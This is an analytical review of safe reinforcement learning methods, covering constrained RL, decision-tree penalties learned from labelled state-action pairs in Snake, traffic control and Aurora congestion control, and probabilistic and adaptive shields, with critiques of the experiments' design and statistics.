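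Constrained reinforcement learning measures unwanted behaviour with a cost that is separate from the reward. The designer defines this cost, for instance as 1 for every flagged action and 0 for all others, and sets a limit d. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below d.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty that adjusts itself, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain. The agent trains on r − λc, where c is the cost of the action and λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round, the program updates the price:

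λ ← λ + η × (measured cost − d)

Here η is a small step size, and λ never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 5 flagged actions per episode, η is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. If the agent takes 12 flagged actions, λ rises to 0.7. If it then takes 3, λ falls to 0.5.

The designer sets a limit on how much of the behaviour to tolerate, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that meets it. With the reward modifier, the designer chooses the penalty and finds out afterwards how much of the behaviour remains. A limit is easier to explain to someone outside the project, but it applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it.

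The two approaches can work together. Carmel and Katz point out that their tree could define undesirable behaviour for other safety methods that require such a definition, which here would mean using the tree as the cost. *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* does something similar with hand-written rules.

### Is labelling easier than writing a rule?

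Carmel and Katz argue that people can often recognise a bad decision without being able to define it, and that their method therefore requires little from the expert. Their experiments do not test this, because simple rules determined the labels. For Aurora, a pair was undesirable if the network had very low latency, the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all ten recent readings, and the agent still lowered its sending rate. For Snake, a pair was undesirable if the snake turned when it was heading towards the apple and had no obstacle nearby.

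The number of labels also suggests that a program applied these rules. At five seconds per pair, a person would need about 133 hours to label the 96,000 pairs for Traffic Control. The trees' high accuracy therefore shows that they can reproduce a known rule. In Aurora, the tree recovered thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, which are close or equal to the threshold in the labelling rule. An expert's intuitive judgements would probably be less consistent and harder to fit.

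Writing the rule directly seems easier for behaviours this simple. Yerushalmi and colleagues wrote a short program to do this for Aurora, and the forbidden runs of rate increases fell from about 10% of steps to 0.34%. Their rule also catches runs that a tree restricted to single state-action pairs could miss, because one increase looks harmless unless the inputs include the previous ones.

Labelling examples makes more sense than writing a rule when the right answer depends on many circumstances. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. A rule would have to anticipate every such combination, while a person could judge each case on sight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) likewise argues that unsafe patterns are easier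 to recognise than to express as numerical costs.

Even then, labelling can take a lot of work. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which relies on experts to label whole runs, lists their workload among its limitations. Labelling a whole run takes fewer judgements than labelling each action, but the program then has to work out which action was at fault. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, do this by giving every step the label of its run. A harmless step will also appear in many safe runs, so with enough data the program can usually learn that it is safe. In their driving and obstacle tasks, however, they still needed a label for every step. They also ask for new labels when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. Carmel and Katz label only once, although retraining may lead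 the agent into states that the original agent seldom visited.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated labellers too. Chirra and colleagues generated their labels with a script that had access to the true cost, and Low and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. But Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person watched a simulated running robot and marked each run in which it fell. With 100 labelled runs per seed and three seeds, their agent stayed upright in 67% of the final runs, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods that learn from labels. This suggests that human labels can work, but each method had only 30 final runs, and a fall is fairly easy to define by rule. A direct test would give one group of experts a fixed amount of time to write rules and another group the same amount of time to label examples, then compare the agents trained on each. Carmel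 and Katz plan a double-blind trial of labelling and of reading the trees, which would cover part of this.

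## What did the penalty achieve in Snake, Traffic Control and network congestion?

Carmel and Katz found that retraining with the penalty reduced the flagged actions by about 93% in Snake, 89.4% in Traffic Control and 60% in Aurora, the network congestion controller, with little change in reward. The reductions are large enough to be convincing, but the experiments do not show whether the agents also improved in ways the labels do not capture, or whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

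### Aurora

Computers send data over shared internet links in small packets. If the senders together exceed what a link can carry, packets wait in a queue, and the link drops any that arrive when the queue is full. In congestion control, each sender has to choose its own rate without knowing the link's capacity or the number of other senders. Its only feedback is the acknowledgements that the receiver returns.

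Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) introduced Aurora, an agent that learns congestion control by reinforcement learning, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Part of their motivation was that CUBIC, the default method in Linux, halves the sending rate after any loss. Some losses have causes other than congestion, such as a phone switching between base stations, and slowing down after them wastes capacity.

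At the start of each short interval, Aurora picks a number a. If a is positive, the sending rate is multiplied by 1 + 0.025a, and if a is negative, the rate is divided by 1 − 0.025a. Choosing 1 therefore raises the rate by 2.5%, and choosing −1 undoes that. The inputs are three statistics for each of the most recent intervals: how fast the latency (the delay) is changing, how the latency compares with the lowest on that connection so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The reward is

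10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent. At 400 packets per second, a latency of 0.1 seconds and no loss, the reward is 4,000 − 100 = 3,900.

Carmel and Katz flagged one behaviour, slowing down on a clear network. In the example, an agent that chooses −1 lowers the rate to about 390 packets per second and loses about 98 points. As in Snake and Traffic Control, the right action usually earns more reward already.

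There may be exceptions, because the labelling rule counts a network as clear when the ratio of packets sent to packets received is below 1.2. At that ratio, one packet in six is missing. Suppose a sender transmits 450 packets per second over a link that carries 400 and has a queue that holds only two packets. The ratio is 1.125, and the queue adds at most 5 milliseconds of delay. Slowing down by one step leaves the throughput at 400 and reduces the loss from 11.1% to 8.9%, which raises the reward by about 44 points. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on some links with queues this short, so the label could have flagged some sensible decisions.

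### The experiments

Carmel and Katz trained 80 models, several for each value of the reward modifier, which sets how harsh the penalty is. Models with a modifier of 1 received no penalty and served as the comparison group.

| | Snake | Traffic Control | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs (undesirable / desirable) | 3,500 / 18,000 | 14,000 / 82,000 | 11,000 / 11,000 |
| Reward modifiers | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | nine values from 1 down to 0.01 |
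| Models per modifier | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Test | 100 games per model | 100 training and testing iterations per model | 1,500 steps, after about 500 to settle |
| Fall in the share of flagged actions | about 93% | about 89.4% | about 60% |
| Change in reward | about −1.5% | Rose | Held or rose |
| Extra training time | about 1% | about 11% per episode | up to 38% |

The reductions are relative to the original agents. If the labelled pairs reflect how often those agents misbehaved, the share of moves flagged in Snake fell from about 16% to 1%, and the share of decisions flagged in Traffic Control fell from about 15% to 1.5%. The true starting share in Snake was probably below 16%, because the pairs came from agents that were still training.

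In all three environments, harsher penalties went with fewer flagged actions. This trend is better evidence than a single comparison between penalised and original agents, because chance variation between models is unlikely to produce a steady trend, though it could produce one good result.

Carmel and Katz suggest that the penalty was less effective in Aurora because the behaviour was already so common. The exceptions described above may also have contributed, since the reward favours some of the flagged slowdowns. A third possible reason is that when the reward is positive, the penalty can't remove more than the whole reward. A flagged action worth 3,900 points still earns 390 with a modifier of 0.1 and 39 with a modifier of 0.01, so making the modifier ten times smaller removes only another 9% of the original reward.

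The 11% increase in training time in Traffic Control is for a single episode. The models with low modifiers also needed 30 to 40 more iterations to converge, so their total training time rose by more than 11%. If they converged within their 100 iterations, the original agents converged within 70, and the total time to convergence rose by at least 59% (100 × 1.11 / 70 ≈ 1.59). The abstract's description of the overhead as "slight" fits only Snake.

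### What the change in reward means

The rise in Traffic Control was expected, because each flagged decision kept a queue waiting for no benefit. It is also a partial check on the main result. An agent could avoid the penalty by giving green to a lane with a single car instead of an empty one, while the jammed lane still waited. If the agents had done this often, waiting time should have increased and lowered the reward.

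In Snake, the reward is a poor measure of time saved. The snake loses a point when it moves away from the apple, but gains the point back when it covers that distance again. The points between one apple and the next therefore add up to the same total for a given starting distance, whatever route the snake takes. A detour still counts as a loss during training, because later rewards are discounted. But if the reported reward is a plain total per game, as it probably is, it mostly reflects the number of apples eaten and barely reflects the time saved. Steps per apple would have been a better measure.

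The 1.5% fall in Snake could easily be chance. Suppose scores have a standard deviation from game to game of 30% of their average. With four models playing 100 games each, the standard error would be 1.5% for the average of one setting and about 2.1% for the difference between two settings. Differences between training runs would increase this error.

### How strong is the evidence?

Each setting had only three to five models. Even if the penalty did nothing, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three penalised models in Traffic Control did better than all three originals. With four models each, as in Snake, the chance is 1 in 70, and with five, as in Aurora, it is 1 in 252. Jordan and colleagues needed more than 100 seeds to rank algorithms reliably, but they were often comparing methods with similar scores. Detecting a fall of about 90% takes far fewer runs, especially alongside a trend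 across several modifiers. The same runs are much weaker evidence about small changes in reward.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments measure the same behaviour that the training penalised. A fall in that behaviour shows that the agents responded to the penalty, but a different label might have revealed new problems. The reward is the only separate measure, and in Snake it is not very informative.

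The share of flagged actions can also fall for two reasons: the agent responds better to traffic jams, or it prevents them and so has fewer chances to respond badly. Suppose a lane is jammed at 30% of decisions and the agent gets half of these wrong, so that 15% of all decisions are flagged. If retraining reduces jams to 10% of decisions and the agent gets a fifth of these wrong, the flagged share falls by 87%, to 2%, but the error rate during jams falls by only 60%, from 50% to 20%. Drivers benefit either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who plans to use the agent at a busier junction, where jams would be frequent again.

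If the decision tree did the counting, its errors would also matter more as the behaviour became rarer. If the tree correctly classifies 99% of desirable pairs and 99% of undesirable pairs, its errors make little difference when 15% of decisions are undesirable. When only 1.5% are undesirable, about two in five of the decisions it flags are false alarms.

### Little conflict between the reward and the goal

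In these experiments, the penalty mostly encouraged behaviour that the reward already favoured. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the harder case, where an agent gets more reward by misbehaving.

The earlier Aurora study by Yerushalmi and colleagues comes closer to that case, because they penalised three rate increases in a row, which can give a sender more throughput. The penalised agent mostly stopped making them and still reached a similar reward, but it needed about 40,000 training epochs, compared with about 3,000 for the original agent. This suggests that a penalty can work even when it opposes the reward, but that training may then take much longer, although the study compared only one agent of each kind.

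The goal in that study was fairness to other senders, but the team counted runs of rate increases and did not measure how much capacity other senders got. An agent could obey the rule against three increases in a row and still take over most of the link by repeatedly raising its rate twice and then lowering it very slightly.

In the two Aurora studies, Carmel and Katz penalise slowing down, while Yerushalmi and colleagues penalise speeding up. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with a single sender on each link and listed fairness among the unsolved problems. A penalty for slowing down could therefore raise the reward in this simulator but also make the agent more aggressive on a shared link. Researchers would have to test the retrained agents alongside other senders to find out.

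### Two possible problems with the Snake label

The rules of the game and the wording of the label make two problems possible, but Carmel and Katz did not test for either.

The label may cover harmless turns. Carmel and Katz first describe the flagged behaviour as switching to another direction while already moving towards the apple, and later as turning away from the apple. These descriptions differ when the apple is in neither the snake's row nor its column, as is true of about nine in ten new apples on a 20-by-20 board. Suppose the apple is five cells up and five to the right. A snake that heads up and then alternates between right and up reaches it in ten moves, the fewest possible. Eight of its turns would be undesirable under the first description, because each leaves a direction that was bringing the snake closer, but none would be undesirable under the second.

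Even under the broader description, the agent could avoid the penalty and still reach the apple in ten moves by going straight up until it was level with the apple and then turning right. By then the apple is no longer above the snake, so the turn does not count as leaving a useful direction. The broader label would therefore do little harm, but it would make the result look better than it is. Part of the 93% reduction could have come from switching from zigzag routes to L-shaped ones that are no faster. Counting only the turns that took the snake further from the apple would show whether it did.

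The other possible problem is that the label would flag detours that long snakes sometimes need. A short snake can usually take the most direct route to the apple, but a long one may enclose itself that way. The label makes an exception only when an obstacle is nearby, which doesn't cover a detour made to avoid a trap several cells ahead.

The label cannot penalize deliberate detours by this agent, because its 12 inputs do not include the shape of the snake's body. The penalty could still remove a habit that happened to help, such as frequent turns that kept the body folded compactly. Losing such a habit could explain the slightly lower reward, but so could chance. Comparing the snakes' lengths at death with and without the penalty could help distinguish the two explanations.

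The problem would be much worse for an agent that could see the whole board. The safest way to play is to follow a fixed loop through every cell, because the head never catches up with the tail. On a 20-by-20 board this strategy collects every apple, but it often turns away from an apple straight ahead. A penalty based on this label would discourage the best strategy, so the small loss of reward in Carmel and Katz's experiment may not carry over to more capable Snake agents.

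### What the trees revealed

In Traffic Control, one branch near the top of the decision tree labels a decision undesirable if the lane from east to west is empty, the lane from north to south has cars in at least one of the segments near the junction, and the north–south lanes going straight on do not get the green light. This roughly matches the labelling rule but is broader, because the rule requires cars in both of the nearest segments. The branch also ignores the lane from west to east, which might be jammed and need the green light. The deeper levels of the tree must correct for these cases, so an engineer who reads only the top would get a slightly wrong rule.

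In Aurora, the tree has 9 levels and an accuracy above 99.5%. One branch labels every increase in the sending rate desirable. Another labels a decrease undesirable if four of the recent readings are below 1.195 and the average of three readings is below 1.2. The labelling rule required all ten readings to be low, so this branch only approximates it. The approximation works because neighbouring readings tend to be similar, but it could wrongly flag a sensible slowdown after a single high reading that the branch does not check.

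An engineer can use these descriptions to see which actions the penalty applies to, but not why the original agent took those actions, because the trees contain nothing about the network's internal calculations.

### The comparison with VIPER

The only other method that Carmel and Katz tested was VIPER, which copies a trained network's policy into a decision tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), because a tree is much easier to check for errors than a network. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes the original procedure as a loop:

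1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Look up what the network would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data in which a state appears more often if a mistake there would be expensive.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and start again. After the last round, keep the best tree.

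Running the tree in the first step matters because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network alone would seldom reach, and training the tree requires examples of what to do in those states.

The weight in the third step is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the value of state s under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action. In the earlier Snake example, going straight was worth 12.4 and turning away 10.4, so the state has a weight of 2 if turning away is the worst action. Next to a wall, where the worst action is worth −100, the weight would be 112.4, and the state would appear 56 times as often. VIPER therefore gives much more weight to avoiding disasters than to avoiding needless turns.

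Carmel and Katz compared the original agent, VIPER's tree and an agent retrained with a modifier of 0.1 over 100 runs each. In Traffic Control, VIPER's tree took far fewer flagged actions than the original agent and earned more reward, and the retrained agent took even fewer flagged actions. In Snake, all three earned similar rewards. VIPER's tree had a slightly smaller share of flagged actions than the original agent, and the retrained agent had the smallest share.

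The tree probably behaved better than the network it was copied from because many of the network's mistakes were irregular. A tree with a limited number of branches cannot reproduce all of them, so it tends to follow the network's usual choice. VIPER also keeps the best of several trees. The improvement fits the view that the flagged behaviour in Traffic Control was mostly incomplete learning, and it means that a designer could remove part of that behaviour without labelling anything.

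The paper reports the rewards inconsistently. In the detailed discussion of Traffic Control, VIPER earned about as much as the retrained agent or slightly more, but according to the closing summary, the retrained agent earned more in both environments. On Snake, the penalty lowered the reward by about 1.5% in the main experiment, but in the comparison with VIPER, the retrained agent earned slightly more than the original. The abstract of the FSE version reports a very slight loss of performance in some cases and an improvement in others, without identifying the cases. The safest reading is that VIPER and the retrained agent earned about the same reward in Traffic Control, and that the penalty made no measurable difference to the reward in Snake.

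Carmel and Katz also argue that their trees are easier to understand:

| | Carmel and Katz's tree | VIPER's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, Traffic Control | 511 | 3,139 |
| Nodes, Snake | 211 | 241 |
| What the tree does | Labels a state-action pair as desirable or undesirable | Chooses an action for every state |
| Features | Combinations of inputs from a hand-written grammar | Raw inputs |

The difference in Traffic Control is large, but the two trees represent different things. VIPER's tree is the whole policy, so an engineer who understood it would know what the agent does in every situation. Carmel and Katz's tree covers one kind of mistake, and the retrained agent is still a neural network that is as hard to read as before. Their tree also benefits from the features in its grammar. A fairer test would give VIPER the same features, particularly since Carmel and Katz's Traffic Control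 tree doubled in depth when they used an unsuitable grammar.

VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), they are much smaller than the trees from DAgger, an earlier method, but do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

Carmel and Katz found the top three levels of VIPER's Snake tree hard to interpret, partly because turning left seemed to be the default even where it made little sense. This is weak evidence against the tree, because each branch at that depth covers many states and the action shown only summarizes what the deeper levels choose.

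### Missing comparisons

Carmel and Katz give two reasons for not testing other safety methods. Those methods need a precise definition of the undesirable behaviour in advance, whereas theirs needs only examples. Their method also lets the designer trade off the behaviour against performance, while the others try to eliminate it completely.

Neither reason rules out a comparison. The simple labelling rules already defined the behaviour precisely, and constrained reinforcement learning can tolerate a set amount of it. Katz had co-authored *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, which describes one such method, using an algorithm called λ-PPO to train agents. A test on Traffic Control could have limited flagged actions to the same share as under the penalty and then compared the rewards.

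Three simpler comparisons would also have been useful. Training the original agents for longer would show how much of the behaviour disappears without a penalty. Applying the same penalty with the hand-written labelling rule would show whether the tree adds anything. Blocking flagged actions in the original agent, without retraining it, would show whether the penalty is worth the extra training.

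### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. As of May 2025, dblp's list of Guy Katz's publications included later papers on shields and on proving properties of neural networks but, judging by the titles, none that continued the work on decision-tree penalties.

Carmel and Katz planned to try replacing the trees with scenario-based programs, in which engineers write each desirable or undesirable behaviour as a small separate program. A related paper that Katz co-wrote, *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025), combines a Python tool for writing such programs with reinforcement learning and formal verification. It does not repeat the Snake or Traffic Control experiments.

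*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels. It uses fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs to find failures. When the system finds unsafe behaviour, it uses fuzz testing again to search for examples of safe behaviour and retrains the agent on them. This requires no expert, but the program must be able to detect failures by itself. Crashes are easy to detect this way and needless turns are much harder, so the two methods suit different kinds of undesirable behaviour.

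## What happens when unsafe moves are blocked instead of penalised?

A shield prevents the agent from taking unsafe actions, whereas a penalty like the one Carmel and Katz used only makes them less attractive. Before each decision, the shield uses a model of the environment to estimate the risk of every action and blocks those that are too risky. This works well while the shield is on, but once it is removed, agents trained with a shield have often behaved less safely than agents that never had one.

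Early shields blocked any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely that outcome was. When outcomes depend partly on chance, this can rule out most actions, so researchers developed *probabilistic* shields, which allow a limited amount of risk.

### How a shield calculates risk

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built a probabilistic shield for a two-player version of Snake. The agent's snake and an opponent move through a maze of corridors, and the agent makes a decision only at crossings. For each crossing, the shield does the following:

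1. It works out which positions both snakes could reach within a set number of steps, called the horizon, and how likely each of the opponent's moves is.
2. For each corridor, it calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the horizon. This assumes that the agent makes the safest choice at every later crossing.
3. It blocks the corridors whose risk is too far above that of the safest one.

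Suppose the opponent enters the left corridor with probability 0.1, and that even the agent's best response then ends in a collision 40% of the time. The risk of going left is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the opponent enters the right corridor with probability 0.05 and the collision rate is the same, the risk of going right is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

An action passes if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where the threshold δ is between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the highest risk allowed here is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the left corridor just passes. With a threshold of 1, the agent can take only the safest corridor.

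This limit depends on the risk of the safest action. If the safest corridor has a risk of 0.3, the same threshold allows risks of up to 0.6. If one corridor is completely safe, the shield blocks every corridor with any risk. A designer can instead set a fixed limit, such as 0.01, and allow only the safest action when no action meets it. Either way, the agent has at least one action available.

Small risks can still add up, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In their example, the agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. At each choice, it can take a safe action or one that adds a separate 10% chance. Taking the first risk and then playing safe gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with a threshold of 0.5 allows this because it is less than twice the minimum risk of 0.1. The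 numbers are the same at the second choice, so the shield allows that risk too. An agent that takes both risks has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, nearly three times the minimum, even though the shield's model is perfect.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every acceptable policy. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the designers accept a risk of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it permits the policy that always fails, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues therefore start with only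 the safest actions and allow more one at a time, checking the total risk after each addition. The resulting shield stays within the limit but forbids some acceptable policies.

### Two-player Snake

A player wins this version of Snake by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. Könighofer and colleagues chose the game because it requires fast decisions and is fun and intuitive enough for teaching. It is also a good test of shields because a snake has to take risks to win. The safety rule is that the agent's head must not hit the other snake or its own body.

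The shield's model includes the full position of both snakes, unlike the 12 inputs of Carmel and Katz's agent. The shield can therefore detect a trap formed by the snake's own body if the trap lies within the horizon.

Calculating the risks for every possible position in advance would take far too long, so the shield calculates them for the next crossing while the snake is still in the corridor. The team timed 200 of these calculations for each horizon, and all of those for horizons up to 17 steps took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below one second, but the slowest took about three. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 steps the average was over 10 seconds. Calculating an earlier shield in advance for a similar maze took about six hours for a horizon of only 10 steps.

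The first agent used a simple form of Q-learning, and its only input was the distance to the next apple. With a 15-step shield, it never lost a training game through a collision. It then won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54. An agent that observes only the distance to an apple cannot learn to avoid another snake, so most of this gap probably comes from the information in the shield's model rather than from better learning.

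### Removing the shield

The next agents used deep Q-learning and received the positions of the walls, snakes and apples, so they could learn to avoid collisions themselves. Könighofer and colleagues trained a cautious agent and a reckless one with different rewards. The cautious agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. The reckless agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. Rewarding any win encouraged it to cut off its opponent.

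The team trained each agent for 270,000 steps in four ways:

- without a shield
- with a strict shield, which blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%
- with the strict shield and a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action
- with a lenient shield, which blocked actions only if the risk was above 50%, and the same penalty

During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones. For the cautious agent, the strict shield did slightly worse than the lenient one because it kept the snake away from apples even when the risk was small, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples.

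Every 10,000 steps, the team played 1,000 games without a shield to find out what the agents had learned. The ranking now reversed. Under both reward schemes, the agents that had trained without a shield generally earned more and had fewer collisions. Penalising blocked actions under the strict shield considerably reduced the cautious agent's collisions, but the same penalty under the lenient shield did not help. For the reckless agent, the final results over 1,000 games were:

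| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Lenient shield and penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the strict shield on, these agents never lost through a collision, only when the opponent ate all its apples first. The differences between 906 and 925 wins could easily be chance, but the gap between 870 wins and 776 or fewer is too large for luck in the test games to explain. Each row seems to come from a single trained agent, so luck in training may also have played a part. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the other reward scheme gave similar results on a different map.

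The reversal most likely happens because Q-learning corrects its estimate for an action only after the agent has taken it. If the shield always blocks a turn into the opponent's path, the agent never loses 100 points for it. The network's estimate for that turn is then based on similar turns, and may well be high if there is an apple in the corridor. The agent also rarely gets into tight spots during training, so it has few chances to learn to escape them.

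Penalising blocked actions should help with the first problem, and it partly did. The reckless agent won 172 fewer times when trained with the strict shield than without a shield, and adding the penalty recovered 78 of those wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision later, not to the moves that directly caused one. Its size may also have been a problem. An action with a 2% risk of losing 100 points loses about 2 points on average, but under the strict shield the agent lost 100 points for it, as many as for a certain collision. The agent therefore had little chance to learn the difference between slight and severe danger.

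The team concludes that a shield needs to stay on after training. If it does, the table suggests that training with one hardly matters, since the agent trained without a shield won 913 games once it was given one. The benefit of training with a shield is that it prevents collisions during training, which matters for a robot but not for a simulated snake.

The Snake results also suggest that blocking the flagged actions of Carmel and Katz's original agents could work well without retraining. However, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a shield added after training can lower performance by forcing the agent to take safe but worse actions. The drop was small in two-player Snake because a collision usually loses the game, so actions that follow the safety rule are mostly also the ones that earn more reward.

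### Shields on traffic lights

A shield can also prevent inefficiency. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) added shields to traffic-light controllers in the SUMO simulator. These shields balance queues but do not prevent crashes, which separate safeguards handle at real traffic signals. They have a similar aim to Carmel and Katz's penalty in Traffic Control.

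At every step, the shield can accept the controller's choice or override it. Each step's score is the difference between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue, plus a fixed penalty if the shield overrides. If the longest queues are 3 and 12 cars, the difference adds 9 to the score. The shield chooses the actions that keep the average score lowest over the long run, so it overrides the controller only when the expected improvement outweighs the penalty.

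The shields are *adaptive*, meaning that their model changes with the traffic. At first, the model counts at most three waiting cars per road. As the shield runs, a program raises this limit when longer queues appear. It also updates the estimated probability of each change in the queues, giving less weight to older observations. In the paper's worked example, a single observation raises one of these probabilities from about 0.006 to 0.013. The program calculates a new shield every 500 time steps. This takes about 0.16 seconds with a limit of nine cars per road and about 15 seconds with a limit of 30.

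The first test used a single crossing where the controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn. After 500 seconds, the share of cars arriving on one road rose to 65%. Queues built up without a shield, and all the shields reduced the total waiting time "by orders of magnitude". Shields with a higher penalty for overriding the controller took longer to start helping. A model that counts at most three cars per road cannot represent an imbalance greater than three, so an override with a penalty of 9 rarely seemed worthwhile until the model's maximum count had risen.

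The second test used part of the Helsinki road network. The team blocked a section of the highway for 5,000 time steps, which forced cars onto smaller roads, and placed a separate shield at each of six junctions. The controller had been set up for normal traffic and could not handle the diverted traffic, but the shields again reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. In a third test, the shield counted only the waiting time of buses. Buses moved faster, but traffic as a whole waited longer.

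These improvements are large partly because the original controllers did not adapt to the traffic. A fixed cycle gives each direction half the green time even if most of the cars are on one road, so almost any controller that responds to queues would do better. The agent in Traffic Control already observes the queues, so a shield would probably help it much less. Pranger and colleagues left tests with deep reinforcement learning to future work.

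### How often agents break simple rules

Shields would be less useful if well-trained agents learned to behave safely by themselves. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as not losing a life or not stepping out of bounds, and checked them on seven agents trained with leading methods of the time. An agent satisfied a property only if it never violated it in 30 games with slightly different starts.

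The agents passed only 72 of the 301 tests, or 24%. All seven agents broke the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties were satisfied by every agent. Some failures involved very easy rules. In the game Assault, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, which costs a life. Holding fire always prevents this, yet every agent let the gun overheat.

Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but a high score did not guarantee safety. Adding a shield made the agents safer but raised their scores only slightly. This suggests following many of the rules earned them little extra reward, so more training on the same reward might not have taught them to follow those rules.

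The shield in this study runs the game a few frames ahead and rejects any action that has no safe continuation. Looking three frames ahead was enough to fix all the violated properties that the team considered simple. The search can grow quickly, because with 18 actions there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, ways to play the next five frames. In practice, the shield first checks what the agent would do anyway and searches further only if that is unsafe.

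A shield that looks only a few frames ahead can't prevent some mistakes, because their effects appear much later. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. With a shield that looked five frames ahead, one of the agents still broke 26 of the 43 properties in every game.

### When the model is wrong

The Atari shield runs the game's own code, so its predictions are exact. Most shields rely on a separate model, and any error in it carries over to the estimated risks. In the Snake example, the right corridor had an estimated risk of 0.02 because the opponent's modelled probability of entering it was 0.05. If the true probability is 0.5, the true risk is 0.2, but the shield still treats that corridor as the safest.

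Estimating the probabilities from data helps only if the shield allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If an agent tries an action 20 times without a collision, the observed risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends up to about 17%. After 1,000 tries without a collision, the upper end is about 0.4%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) bases its shields on the worst case within such intervals. In tests in several environments, including versions of Pacman, these shields met the required level of safety with small and medium amounts of data, while shields based on observed frequencies often missed it.

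The cautious shields earned less reward when data was scarce, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. Each setting had only three seeds and 15 test episodes, too few to measure rare failures. The stronger evidence is a proof that the shield meets the safety requirement whenever the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

That method needs data before training starts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent trains and normally update the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer only has to specify which states can follow each action. In one of their five environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The results show both the benefit and the cost of caution:

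| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Learned probabilities | About 4% | 8.27 |
| Exact probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The shield with learned probabilities was about as safe as the one with exact probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. One cause is that a cautious shield blocks unfamiliar actions, so the program never collects the data that might show them to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of the total, bypass the shield. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the environments, but left those moves unprotected during training.

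A good estimate of the probabilities cannot make up for a short horizon. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, but with a horizon of 100 steps, none were.

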